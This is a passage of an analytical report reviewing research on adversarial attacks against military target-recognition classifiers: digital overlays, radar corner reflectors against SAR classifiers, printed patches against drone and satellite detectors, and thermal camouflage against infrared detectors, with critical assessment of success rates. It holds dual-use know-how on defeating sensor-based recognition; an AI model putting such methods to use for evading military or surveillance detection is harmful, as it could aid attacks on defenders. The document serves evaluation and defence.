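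They tested the last claim on voice recordings. A program identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. An optimized attack lowered this to 70%, plain static to 56% and a slightly reduced sampling rate to 32%. The optimized attack was designed for a different program, one that transcribes speech, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack could succeed every time against that program if the attacker had full access to it and delivered the audio digitally.

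Their conclusion also concerns only the risk that optimization adds. If a net or static works better than a computed pattern, the enemy will use that instead, and the defender's worst-case reliability will be no higher than it would have been against the pattern. The report is therefore not evidence that military classifiers are reliable against an enemy.

Zhang and colleagues left out decoys and attacks through the defender's network. They reasoned that an enemy inside the network could do more damage in other ways. That is often true, but the defender would notice a dead camera and repair it, and might go months without noticing that a detector was missing tanks.

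### A digital attack on military vehicles

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch research organization, studied the kind of attack that RAND set aside. They trained a detector on public video of nine vehicles at ranges of 1,000 to 4,500 meters, then computed a single faint pattern that could be laid over every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. An operator watching the video would probably not notice the pattern, so this is a plausible case for the first row of Gilmer's list.

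The pattern was computed from only two vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, and then tested on the other seven. The widely quoted cut of more than 95% in median precision holds for only one of the three sensor settings, mid-wave infrared by day.

| Sensor | Mean precision without the pattern | With the pattern | Median cut across seven vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-wave infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
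| Mid-wave infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 78% |

A second daytime infrared pattern, computed from vehicles at 1,500 meters, cut precision by an average of 89% at seven other ranges. (The abstract gives a median cut above 95% for this pattern too, but the median of the figures for the separate ranges is 90%.) Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the optimization caused the drop.

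The patterns worked poorly on other sensors. The pattern for daytime infrared cut precision by 39% at night and by 29% in visible light. The pattern for visible light cut it by 7% or less in infrared. Each sensor setting had its own detector, so the change of detector may explain some of their poor performance.

The attacker needs full access to the detector to compute the pattern, and access to the camera or its output to apply it. Van Lier and colleagues list insiders, theft, maintenance visits and the supply chain as possible routes. They consider a successful attack generally improbable, but think the consequences would be severe. Their result shows that an enemy with both kinds of access can prepare one pattern in advance, without recomputing it for each vehicle or frame, but not that paint on a tank would have the same effect.

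The TNO and RAND results, which describe enemies with different options, therefore don't conflict. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that success rates cannot be compared directly across threat models. Some published results don't measure an attack. Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* reports a wargame in which disguising an airfield increased detection time from 1 second to 358 seconds and defeated the raid. Chen had set the disguise's effect in the software, as a random factor between 0.1 and 0.9, so the game shows what would follow if such a disguise worked but doesn't test whether one would.

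### What has changed since 2022

Physical attacks are still generally weaker than digital ones. *FRAME* (2025) collected published work and found lower success rates for physical attacks in every field. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered an entire Peugeot 307 with optimized camouflage, which they believe was the first such test with measured results on a real car. The camouflage had a measurable effect outdoors, though a much smaller one than in simulation. The test put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the pattern came from work on a different car model and had to be enlarged from a small scale.

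Other results are less reassuring for the defender. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66 to 73% of the time against three families of detectors, though it worked somewhat less well than in simulation. In one overhead setting in *ARMOR* (2026), a printed patch on a car's roof worked nearly as well as its digital version.

RAND also relied on the fact that attacks at the time affected only one type of sensor. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) describes newer attacks that work on both visible and infrared cameras, and others that target tracking. RAND's conclusion still seems roughly right for a moving vehicle observed by several kinds of sensor, but it is now weaker for a single camera at short range. Zhang and colleagues had themselves warned that the risk could grow.

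### How the choice of set changes the value

In the earlier tank game, the defender could guarantee 56.4% by mixing classifiers A and B. If the analyst adds a digital overlay that leaves both classifiers at 5%, the game's value drops to 5%. That is correct if the enemy can reach the video stream and far too low if it can't. Now suppose the enemy can't reach the stream but has a heavy net that leaves both classifiers at 40%. If the analyst omits the net, the calculated value is 56.4%, but the true value is 40%.

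A norm-bounded set can understate reliability because it includes the overlay, which the enemy can't use, and can also overstate it because it leaves out the net, which the enemy can use. If the defender trains both classifiers until they recognize 90% of tanks under the overlay, the value calculated from the overlay alone rises from 5% to 90%, but the value against the enemy with the net is still 40%. The training may also make the classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. In the eyeglass experiment by Wu and colleagues, the best network trained against small changes was about 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered faces than the original network.

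When the enemy's abilities are uncertain, the analyst can calculate reliability twice. A list of only the changes that the enemy can certainly make gives an upper limit, here 40%. A list of every change that the defender cannot rule out gives a lower limit, here 5%, provided the list is complete. The difference also shows how much a security measure could help. If encrypting the video stream would reliably keep the overlay out, it would raise the guaranteed success rate by 35 points without any change to the classifiers.

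## How well do attacks on radar target recognition work?

In a simulation study, four metal reflectors placed around a vehicle made a standard radar classifier misidentify it in about 70% of images, even though the attacker did not know the radar's position in advance. According to the study, nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack against a radar in flight.

### How a SAR image arises

A synthetic aperture radar sends out a long series of identical pulses as it flies past a scene. Each pulse returns as a mixture of echoes from everything in view. An object at distance r returns an echo after time 2r/c, where c is the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. Delay alone cannot separate two objects at the same distance, but the radar's distance to each one changes slightly differently as it moves. Software uses these changes over many pulses to work out where along the flight path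 each echo came from. In the final gray image, a pixel's brightness shows how much energy that spot reflected back to the radar.

Vehicles usually look bright because their metal surfaces and right angles return much of the radar pulse. A smooth surface that faces away from the radar looks dark because it reflects the pulse elsewhere.

The simulated radar used a wavelength of about 3 cm, tens of thousands of times that of visible light. A printed pattern doesn't change how a surface reflects such waves, so the patterns that fool cameras don't fool this radar. The enemy has to change the energy that reaches the radar by reflecting more, absorbing some or transmitting its own signal. Zhang and colleagues at RAND thought radar-absorbing paint too costly for ground objects, so they studied corner reflectors instead. These are cheap, portable metal shapes that send a pulse back toward its source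 and show up as bright spots.

Researchers can simulate reflectors without a radar because echoes roughly add up:

image of (scene + reflectors) ≈ image of scene + image of reflectors.

They can therefore take an existing radar image, calculate the reflectors' echoes and add the two.

### What does 99% accuracy on MSTAR mean?

Studies nearly always use existing images from MSTAR, a 1990s collection covering ten vehicle types. In *SAAIPAA*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) trained five standard networks on it, and all scored between 98.8% and 99.7%.

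The task is easier than it sounds. Each image is a small crop with the vehicle near the center, so the classifier doesn't have to find the vehicle. In the standard test, the radar's downward angle is also almost the same as in training, and each type of vehicle stands on its own patch of ground. Shaya's network could recognize that ground with the vehicle blanked out.

Researchers have warned since 2004 that classifiers can rely on the background to identify vehicles. Shaya cites one study in which a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the researchers removed the background, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle instead. In another, accuracy fell to 50–60% when the researchers swapped the background in the test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the problem to the brightness and texture of the ground, which are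 linked closely enough to vehicle type that a network can use them to classify.

An accuracy of 99% on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence about performance in the field. An attack's success rate on MSTAR may not hold for a fielded classifier either, because a network that relies partly on the ground may be easier or harder to fool with reflectors than one that relies on the vehicle.

### From pixel changes to plausible echoes

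The first attacks altered digital data. *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) describes experiments from 2020 that added optimized noise to MSTAR images and, for a second dataset, to the raw radar data before image formation. A later digital method, *SRAW-Attack* (2026), warps the image slightly and exploits networks' reliance on the background.

An enemy on the ground can't make these changes without access to the defender's computers, so researchers began to restrict the changes to plausible scattering points. Radar engineers often describe a vehicle as a set of such points, each returning an echo of a certain strength. A Chinese paper, *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法*, describes an attack that adjusts only the points' position and strength. The points must lie within the vehicle's outline, and their strength must stay within the range a radar can record. The attack succeeded 35.81%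 of the time on average across ten networks, and its designers checked it with simulated radar echoes.

Some attacks of this type are less careful. According to Lemeire and colleagues, an earlier one put bright points in the vehicle's radar shadow, where nothing can reflect because no pulse arrives. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and Mao, 2024) calls such work only "pseudo-physical" because it applies the physics of scattering to finished images and leaves out the process that forms them.

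### RAND's reflector test

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors against a vehicle detector by adding simulated reflections to a public set of images in which MSTAR vehicles had been pasted onto wider radar backgrounds.

They scored the detector by mean average precision, counting a report as right only if it gave both the correct vehicle type and an accurate location. Suppose a scene contains two tanks and the detector makes three reports. Ranked from most to least confident, they are right, wrong and right. One report out of one is correct when it finds the first tank, and two out of three are correct when it finds the second. The average precision for tanks is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 83%. A tank it never finds counts as 0. The mean average precision is the average of these scores over all the vehicle types.

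| Reflectors in the test scenes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| At random places | 57% |
| At the center of vehicles | 32% |
| At the center of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The starting score of 57% is normal for this type of detector, which scores 40 to 60% on a standard benchmark. The score is not comparable with 99% accuracy on cropped images.

A tester who scattered reflectors at random would have concluded that they do no harm, but an enemy chooses where to put them. When Zhang and colleagues tried every possible position for three reflectors on a few images, the reflectors did the most harm when they were close together near a single vehicle.

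Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors at their centers. It could then recognize vehicles "through" reflectors in the same position, and they concluded that the tactic was ineffective. That conclusion holds for this placement, but they report no test in which the enemy responded to the retraining by moving the reflectors.

The defender can respond faster, since it can distribute new software within hours, while the enemy has to send people out to move metal. But the defender first has to notice the problem, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard when an attack causes misses, because nothing appears on the screen.

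### The Adelaide simulation

Lemeire and colleagues gave the attacker a harder task. The attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the radar's specifications, but doesn't know the direction from which the radar will view the vehicle, and must use one arrangement of reflectors per vehicle type for every view.

A program searches for the reflector positions and orientations that most increase the classifier's average loss over views from all around the vehicle. Expectation over transformation, the method used to make the turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle, uses the same idea. With four reflectors, the program has only 13 numbers to adjust, compared with thousands of pixels for a digital attacker. It calculates each reflector's echo from the physics of reflection and puts that echo through the same processing steps as a real radar signal.

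The main target was AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images that classified 99.6% of unaltered images correctly. The fooling rate in the table is the share of those correct classifications that become wrong once the reflectors are added. The figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper, which renamed the method SAIPAS.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing direction | Fooling rate |
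|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, optimized | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, optimized | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimized | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, optimized | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, optimized | Exactly | 99.2% |

The first and third rows are better evidence about placement than RAND's test because both use four reflectors that together cover every direction and draw on the same range of positions. Choosing the arrangement instead of drawing it at random raises the fooling rate about ninefold. Part of the difference may come from being close to the vehicle, since random positions could fall anywhere in the scene. An enemy can still choose to put reflectors there, which a random test does not do.

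Earlier studies reported figures like the 99.2% in the last row because they assumed that the attacker knew the exact viewing direction. An enemy can predict a satellite's orbit, which narrows the possible directions. But ICEYE alone was operating 48 radar satellites in June 2025, and an aircraft can approach from any side.

The 69.1% fooling rate probably understates the worst case in this simulation, because it depends on how well the program searched. With the same number of attempts, four search methods reached rates between 35% and 64%, and tuning the best one raised its rate to 69.1%. When Lemeire and colleagues let each reflector face any direction instead of spacing the directions evenly, the rate dropped to 47.3%. The wider choice includes all the evenly spaced arrangements, so its best attack must be at least as strong, but the search failed to find it. A defender who had tested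 only with the weakest method would have expected the attack to fail on roughly 65% of images, when the tuned search failed on only 31%.

Attacks transferred unevenly between networks. Reflectors optimized against AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Attacks designed on the other networks worked less well on a different one, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool with transferred attacks. The first version of the paper gave a different pair of networks as its example of good transfer, so the details of the simulation may affect which pairs work. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, and an enemy without the defender's training data would probably do worse.

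### Has anyone tried this on a real radar?

The simulation leaves out pulses that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle's hull. It also leaves out cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be outdoors. MSTAR images don't record absolute signal strength, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector would be compared with the vehicle. The crew would also have to place each reflector precisely, perhaps where it obstructs a turret or a sight, and set everything up again after moving, so the attack suits a parked missile launcher better than a tank that moves often.

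Lemeire and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no end-to-end physical test of an attack on SAR target recognition, with real objects on the ground and a radar flying overhead. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

The closest published experiment, reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), took place on a laboratory bench. A small radar scanned an object from a moving stage while a second radar transmitted interfering signals, which added a plausible but false target to the measured signal. Most of the evaluation applied simulated attacks to measured data. The experiment tested short-range image formation and included no classifier of military vehicles, so it supports only one step of an attack on radar target recognition.

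Other researchers are working on attacks that use transmitters. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues propose one based on an active jammer in *基于有源干扰机的SAR智能识别对抗方法*. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) weaken part of the image instead of brightening it, and claim only "strong potential" for a physical version through jamming. The RAND report argued that an enemy with a good enough jammer has no reason to target only the classifier, because it could insert false objects that fool people too. That seems right for a powerful jammer that can track the radar accurately. An attack tuned to the classifier might work with a weaker signal, but this remains to be shown.

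### Do reflectors give the vehicle away?

RAND's main practical objection is that reflectors attract attention to whatever they are meant to hide. Bright spots in a radar image usually indicate man-made objects, and simple software can find them without machine learning. The defender can then send a camera or ask an analyst to check. This objection is convincing if the enemy wants a vehicle to go unnoticed.

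Lemeire and colleagues instead consider an attacker who accepts that the radar will detect the vehicle and tries to get it misidentified. People find radar images hard to read, so they depend more on the classifier's label than they would with a photograph. In RAND's scenario, analysts review only the detections that the classifier labels as a valuable target, so they may never see a missile launcher labeled as an ordinary truck, however bright it is in the radar image.

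But the 69.1% counts any wrong answer as a success, and many wrong answers would be useless to the enemy. Eight of the ten MSTAR types are combat vehicles, and the other two are a truck and a bulldozer. A T-72 tank that the classifier calls a T-62 is still a target. If any of the errors are of this kind, reflectors must make combat vehicles pass for harmless ones less than 69.1% of the time. The study doesn't report that rate, which is the one that matters to a defender deciding whether to fire.

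## How well do attacks on classifiers of overhead imagery work?

Printed patterns on car roofs have cut a detector's confidence by 25 to 80% in video taken from 40 to 60 meters up. In a RAND test with a drone flying as high as 400 feet (about 120 meters), printed patterns had at most a slight effect, and none above about 100 feet (30 meters). Researchers have tested these attacks outdoors, unlike attacks on radar classifiers, but only in small trials with a few vehicles.

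### Few pixels and many views

An overhead camera is far from its target, so a vehicle fills few pixels. In xView, a public collection of satellite images, each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a pattern 4 feet (1.2 meters) wide is 4 pixels across. Any detail smaller than a pixel blends into a single color before the classifier receives the image.

The number of pixels a vehicle covers also changes quickly with height. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports that in simulated drone images, the median vehicle covered 5,455 pixels from 20 meters and 694 from 60 meters. When the camera looks 70 degrees away from straight down, a flat roof appears about a third as deep as it does from directly above. Haze also reduces contrast. The enemy has to choose one pattern and size before it knows the height, angle or weather.

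### What a patch suppresses

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers a small part of the scene but can change that part as much as the attacker likes. Many detectors give a large number of possible boxes in each image an objectness score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely each box is to contain an object. They report only the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.4 or 0.5. To hide a vehicle, attackers usually optimize the patch to lower the highest objectness score in the image, so that no box on the vehicle reaches the threshold.

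In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tested computer-generated patches, comparable to the tires on Russian bombers, on aircraft in satellite images. They added the patches digitally and compared them with random noise of the same size. They counted the detector's original detections as correct, so its average precision without a patch was 100% by definition.

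| Patch | Average precision with random noise | With the optimized patch |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, a fifth of the width and height of the box around it | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| On the aircraft, a tenth of the width and height | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the aircraft, a fifth of the width and height | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch did the most damage, but noise of the same size did half as much. The small patch is better evidence that optimization matters. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but did not test one.

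### RAND's Jeep

Zhang and colleagues at RAND used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the California desert. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The drone recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet. The main patches were 4 feet square, and the team fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. The attacker had full knowledge of three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images.

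According to the RAND report, digital versions of the patches cut detection rates to nearly zero on all three detectors. The technical paper's figures show this for precision but not for the share of vehicles found. (That share is an average over increasingly strict requirements for the position of the box.)

| Detector trained on | Mean average precision: no patch, then larger patch | Share of vehicles or other objects found: no patch | With a random pattern | With the larger patch |
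|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05, then 0.02 | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 0.45, then 0.00 | 62% | 38% | 1% |
| Drone photographs of a Humvee | 0.71, then 0.02 | 77% | 76% | 73% |

Only the car detector worked reasonably well before the attack and stopped finding its targets under attack. The satellite detector was poor to begin with. The Humvee detector produced many false detections on the patch, which ruined its precision, but it still found the Humvee almost as often as before. Such an attack might waste an analyst's time, but it would not hide a vehicle.

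RAND's two accounts of the outdoor result differ. Zhang and colleagues report that at about 100 feet the patches stopped the detectors from locating the Jeep correctly, causing them to report it as two objects, and that this effect disappeared at greater heights. Hartnett and colleagues could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". Both can be true if the patches were intended to hide the Jeep, because a detector that reports it as two objects has still detected it. Neither account gives the number of successes at each height, so the limit of 100 feet is a rough observation.

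Printing probably did not cause the failure, because the printed patches still triggered false reports in close-up phone pictures. Size is a likelier cause. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size made the attack fail, and the change of size outdoors was far greater. A patch 160 pixels wide in a satellite image represents a square 48 meters across, but the team printed it 1.2 meters across. If the drone's lens had a typical 84-degree field of view, the printed patch would be about 160 pixels wide from 27 feet, 43 from 100 feet and 11 from 400 feet.

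The team optimized only one of its patches to work at different sizes, and only from half to double the original size. The test therefore shows that a patch made for one size can fail at another. It is weak evidence about an enemy who knows roughly how high the drone will fly and makes the patch for that height.

### Three cars in a street and a car park

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues optimized each patch with full access to the detector, using earlier pictures of the place where they would test it. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. One design was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 meters on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 meters long.

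For each car, they divided the average objectness score with the printed patch by the average score without it. They also pasted the same designs into pictures of the same places, which allows a rough comparison between digital and printed patches. (The digital figures average over all cars in the pictures, so the two measures are not identical.)

| Place and patch | Score left by a random pattern, digital | Score left by the optimized patch, digital | Score left by the optimized patch, printed |
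|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 (two cars, six conditions) |
| Street, strips around the car | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 (two cars) |
| Car park, roof | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 (three cars) |

In the street, the roof patches lost essentially none of their effect when printed, while the strips lost about half. In the car park, the printed roof patches reduced the score by 51% on average, compared with 88% for the digital versions.

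A random pattern also reduced the score by 51% in the digital car park test. Du and colleagues did not print any random patterns, so the car park result could come largely from covering the roof with something unfamiliar. This explanation fits the street result less well, because the printed patches worked much better there than random patterns had in the digital test.

A patch can also lower a car's score without hiding the car. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch and keeps 75% of that with one, its average score is 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will usually still report it. If it keeps 25%, the average is 0.23, and the detector will usually miss it.

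Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part with the same type of detector and the same designs, again with full access. The strips reduced the objectness score by 85.51% and the roof patch reduced it by 72.59%. They contrast this with outdoor results in which roof patches did better, leaving 19.7% to 34.3% of the score. Those outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues' street, so they are not a second field test. The range also leaves out the car park, where one roof patch left 74.6% of the score.

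Woo and Lee offer a plausible reason for the reversal. A roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground work only if the car is in the right place between them and both appear to the camera as planned. But the strips' advantage in digital tests also depends on the measure. The roof patch reduced mean average precision slightly more, from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the strips. A random pattern on the roof was enough to reduce it to 20.0%, most of the same drop.

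Neither team tested printed patches in haze. Woo and Lee simulated fog, rain, snow and changes of light, which lowered the detector's precision from 56.2% to 34.2% even without a patch. The simulated weather weakened the attack a little, but the strips still reduced the objectness score by 78%.

### How height, angle and one pattern for every view weaken a patch

Shrestha and colleagues varied height and angle separately in simulation. They optimized a 2-meter roof patch using colors a printer could reproduce, then tested it on three vehicles not used in the optimization. The table shows how often the patch stopped one network, which labels every pixel in an image, from outlining a vehicle it could otherwise outline.

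| Height, camera looking almost straight down | Success rate | Angle from straight down, all heights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% | 0–10° | 28.9% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% | 20–30° | 17.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% | 40–50° | 4.0% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% | 60–70° | 0% |

Doubling the height removed most of the effect. Against four ordinary detectors, which draw bounding boxes, the patch hardly worked at any height. It succeeded in 2.9 to 5.3% of cases, compared with 1.1 to 4.9% for an unoptimized decal of the same size.

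These rates may be low partly because the search for patterns was weak. In an attack on another pixel-labeling network, the first optimized patch succeeded in 0.5% of cases, about as often as a plain decal. After Shrestha and colleagues fixed the optimization, the rate rose to 5.9%.

They also measured how much less often an attack succeeds when it uses one general patch for every image. On 24 images taken from almost straight above, the general patch succeeded 42% of the time, while printable patches of the same size, computed separately for each image, succeeded every time. An enemy with a parked vehicle and a predictable satellite overhead can more nearly tailor a patch to the image than an enemy whose truck a drone might photograph anywhere.

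Shrestha and colleagues tested their attack physically by putting printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographing them from distances equivalent to real flying heights. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of pictures taken within the simulated range of heights. Its one success was at a lower height. They conclude that the true success rate within the range is below 13.3% at 95% confidence, which does not rule out the 12.1% they expected from simulation. The calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. With seven independent trials, the limit would be 35%. Tests on models are also weak evidence about full-size vehicles in outdoor light.

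These results suggest that a printed patch can work almost as well as a digital one when the attacker knows the place, height and angle, and the patch fills enough pixels. If one of these conditions is less favorable, about half the reduction in score may remain, and almost none may remain if the patch appears at the wrong size. The success of *ARMOR*'s printed roof patch fits this pattern. The tests covered too few vehicles and heights to give a reliable single percentage for how much of their effect patches lose when printed.

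### Does a detection every 3.3 seconds defeat a patch?

RAND's report also argues against patches on moving vehicles. Even if a patch succeeds in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second still reports the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average (1/(0.01 × 30) = 3.3). Zhang and colleagues think this is enough for clever software to track the vehicle. They state in an endnote that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors.

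The 99% figure alone implies an average of 18 detections a minute. Independent errors would spread those detections across the minute, but if the errors are correlated, all 18 could fall within the same 0.6 seconds.

The classifier's answers on neighboring frames are very likely to be correlated. A drone that flies at 20 meters a second moves 67 cm between frames, which changes the viewing angle to a vehicle 120 meters away by at most about a third of a degree. The patch, the sunlight and the background stay practically the same, so the classifier usually gives the same answer.

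To see how much this matters, suppose the patch either works or fails for a whole block of frames, and has a 1% chance of failing in each block, independently of the others.

| Length of a block | Average wait for a detection | Chance of no detection in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | about 1 in 70 million |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 94% |

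The patch succeeds in 99% of frames in every row, but depending on the row, the vehicle is either almost certain to be found within a minute or quite likely to escape.

The field data suggest that the result depends partly on conditions that last much longer than one frame. In Du and colleagues' car park, one car kept 21% of its score and another 75%, averaged over video with roughly a thousand frames. Random variation that was independent from frame to frame would have averaged out. In the test with die-cast models, the decal lowered the detector's confidence by about one percentage point or less at six of the seven camera positions, and by 15 points at the seventh.

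RAND's argument still has some merit, because a moving drone's view soon changes. If the drone descends by a tenth of its height, the patch grows by about 11% in the image, and a change of similar size canceled the attack in RAND's digital example. The blocks may therefore last seconds for a drone that circles or descends, and much longer for one that hovers. If a satellite takes only one picture, the defender has no later frame in which the attack might fail.

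Tracking software also has to separate real detections from false alarms. Suppose it accepts a vehicle only after three detections within ten frames. If an attack fails to hide the vehicle in 1% of frames, and these failures are independent, the software will accept the vehicle in only about 1 in 8,800 stretches of ten frames. Correlated failures come in bursts, which are rarer but easier to confirm. Software that can link single detections several seconds apart doesn't need a burst, but it will also link more false alarms.

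To measure how well the patterns hide a vehicle from a drone, testers would have to count whole passes instead of frames. For each pass, they would record how long the detector goes without finding the vehicle and whether the tracking software picks it up at all. They would vary the height, angle, speed and vehicle, and test random patterns as well as optimized ones. Du and colleagues' 7,351 frames, at 25 frames a second, are far too little for this, since they amount to less than five minutes of video of three cars. If 29 independent passes under the same conditions produced no track, testers could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a track is below about 10% per pass.

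## How well do attacks on infrared detectors work?

In filmed tests, patterned clothing hid people from infrared detectors in most images at up to about 8 meters, and stickers hid two real cars in 91% of images. These attacks worked better than printed patches did in outdoor tests against drones, but mostly at much shorter range, and none was tested on a military sensor.

### What a thermal camera records

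An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square meter of a surface emits:

j = εσT⁴.

T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how readily the surface radiates. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.8 for a car body and 0.1 for aluminum. Printing a pattern on a surface changes its color but has little direct effect on its temperature or emissivity, so a pattern that works against an ordinary camera mostly disappears in a thermal image.

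Sunlight, however, makes a printed pattern visible in infrared by warming it unevenly. According to *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a black surface absorbs about 90% of the sunlight that falls on it and a white one about 20%. The pattern should fade from view at night, when thermal cameras are most useful.

Physical attacks change the thermal image in three ways. Some use heat sources or cold packs to change the temperature directly. Powered sources need a battery, and heat spreads, which blurs the pattern. Others use insulation to keep body heat from reaching the outside, so the covered area looks cold. The rest use surfaces with different emissivities, which look different even at the same temperature and give sharper edges.

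Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, argue that emissivity patterns also withstand changes in the weather, because a change of temperature scales the radiation from every part of the pattern together. This is only partly right. An opaque surface that radiates poorly also reflects more radiation from its surroundings. If both parts of a pattern have temperature T and the surroundings they reflect have temperature Tₛ, the difference between them is

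(ε₁ − ε₂)σ(T⁴ − Tₛ⁴).

The pattern disappears when the object is the same temperature as its surroundings. Huang and colleagues assume that the object is warmer, which is reasonable for a car with its engine running but less so for one that has been parked in the shade all day.

The early demonstrations used the first two methods. In 2021 a group at Tsinghua University fooled a pedestrian detector with a board of small light bulbs. In 2022 the group made insulated clothing, with a pattern like a QR code, that worked from several angles. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the same group, acknowledges that the clothing looked strange and took seven people 15 days to make. It also reports that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, so the arrangement of warm and cold areas mattered more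 than hiding as much heat as possible.

### Three tests on people in 2026

Three papers from 2026 tested newer versions on people. In March, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used wearable cold patches in *Thermal Topology Collapse*. In August, the Tsinghua group tested new clothing with the insulation hidden on the inside, in a pattern designed on a 3D model of a person. In October, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested fixed patches of differing emissivity and a panel whose emissivity can be switched electrically, in *AdvDyn*. The table covers only what they built and filmed. YOLO is a popular family of general-purpose detection programs.

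| Attack | Detector and attacker's knowledge | Range and angles | Material filmed | Success indoors | Success outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold patches (Hu and colleagues) | YOLOv3, confidence scores only | 4.8–8.4 m, angles not given | 232 images | Not given separately | 92.6% overall |
| Insulated clothing (Zhu and colleagues) | YOLOv9, full knowledge | 3–7 m, all directions | 100 videos of 8 volunteers | 80.1% | 76.9% |
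| Fixed patches (Chen and colleagues) | YOLOv5, full knowledge | 2–8 m, up to 45° to either side | 24 videos indoors, outdoor number not given | 94.5% | 82.4% in open country, 52.8% in a city |
| Switchable panel (Chen and colleagues) | YOLOv5, full knowledge | Not given for these rates | Number not given | Not given | 82.4% in open country, 56.3% in a city |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks because the tests defined success differently. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence stayed below 0.5 for the cold patches, 0.7 for the clothing and 0.3 for the fixed patches. In a digital test by Long and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased one attack's success rate from 64.0% to 75.6%.

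The filmed scenes may also have been easy. Hu and colleagues' pattern succeeded in 62.4% of cases when they added it digitally to street images, but in 92.6% when people wore it. Digital attacks usually succeed more often than physical ones, and the order was likely reversed here because the people stood close to the camera. Even within this short range, success fell from 100% at 6 meters to 85.3% at 8.4 meters. The physical results include no comparison with randomly placed patches.

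The clothing test is the most informative because it compares the optimized clothing with controls. The same volunteers also wore ordinary clothes, which hid them in 7 to 8% of images, and clothes with randomly placed insulation, which hid them in 23 to 27%. Compared with random placement, optimization roughly tripled the effect of the insulation. A third of the 6,000 images showed the optimized clothing. All the images came from videos of eight people turning on the spot, so they amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent trials.

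Zhu and colleagues also tested when the clothing failed. It worked almost as well in fog as in sunshine, but its success dropped quickly beyond 8 meters. For people standing, crossing the arms covered part of the pattern and cut success from 81% to 61%. Above about 30 °C, the insulated areas were nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern faded.

### Does a switchable pattern help?

Chen and colleagues, from China's National University of Defense Technology, present their work as a way to protect military equipment, but they tested it on pedestrians. The success of their fixed patches depended on the background. A pattern designed for open country succeeded 91.2% of the time there and 31.0% in a city. One designed for the city succeeded 80.4% of the time there and 68.6% in open country.

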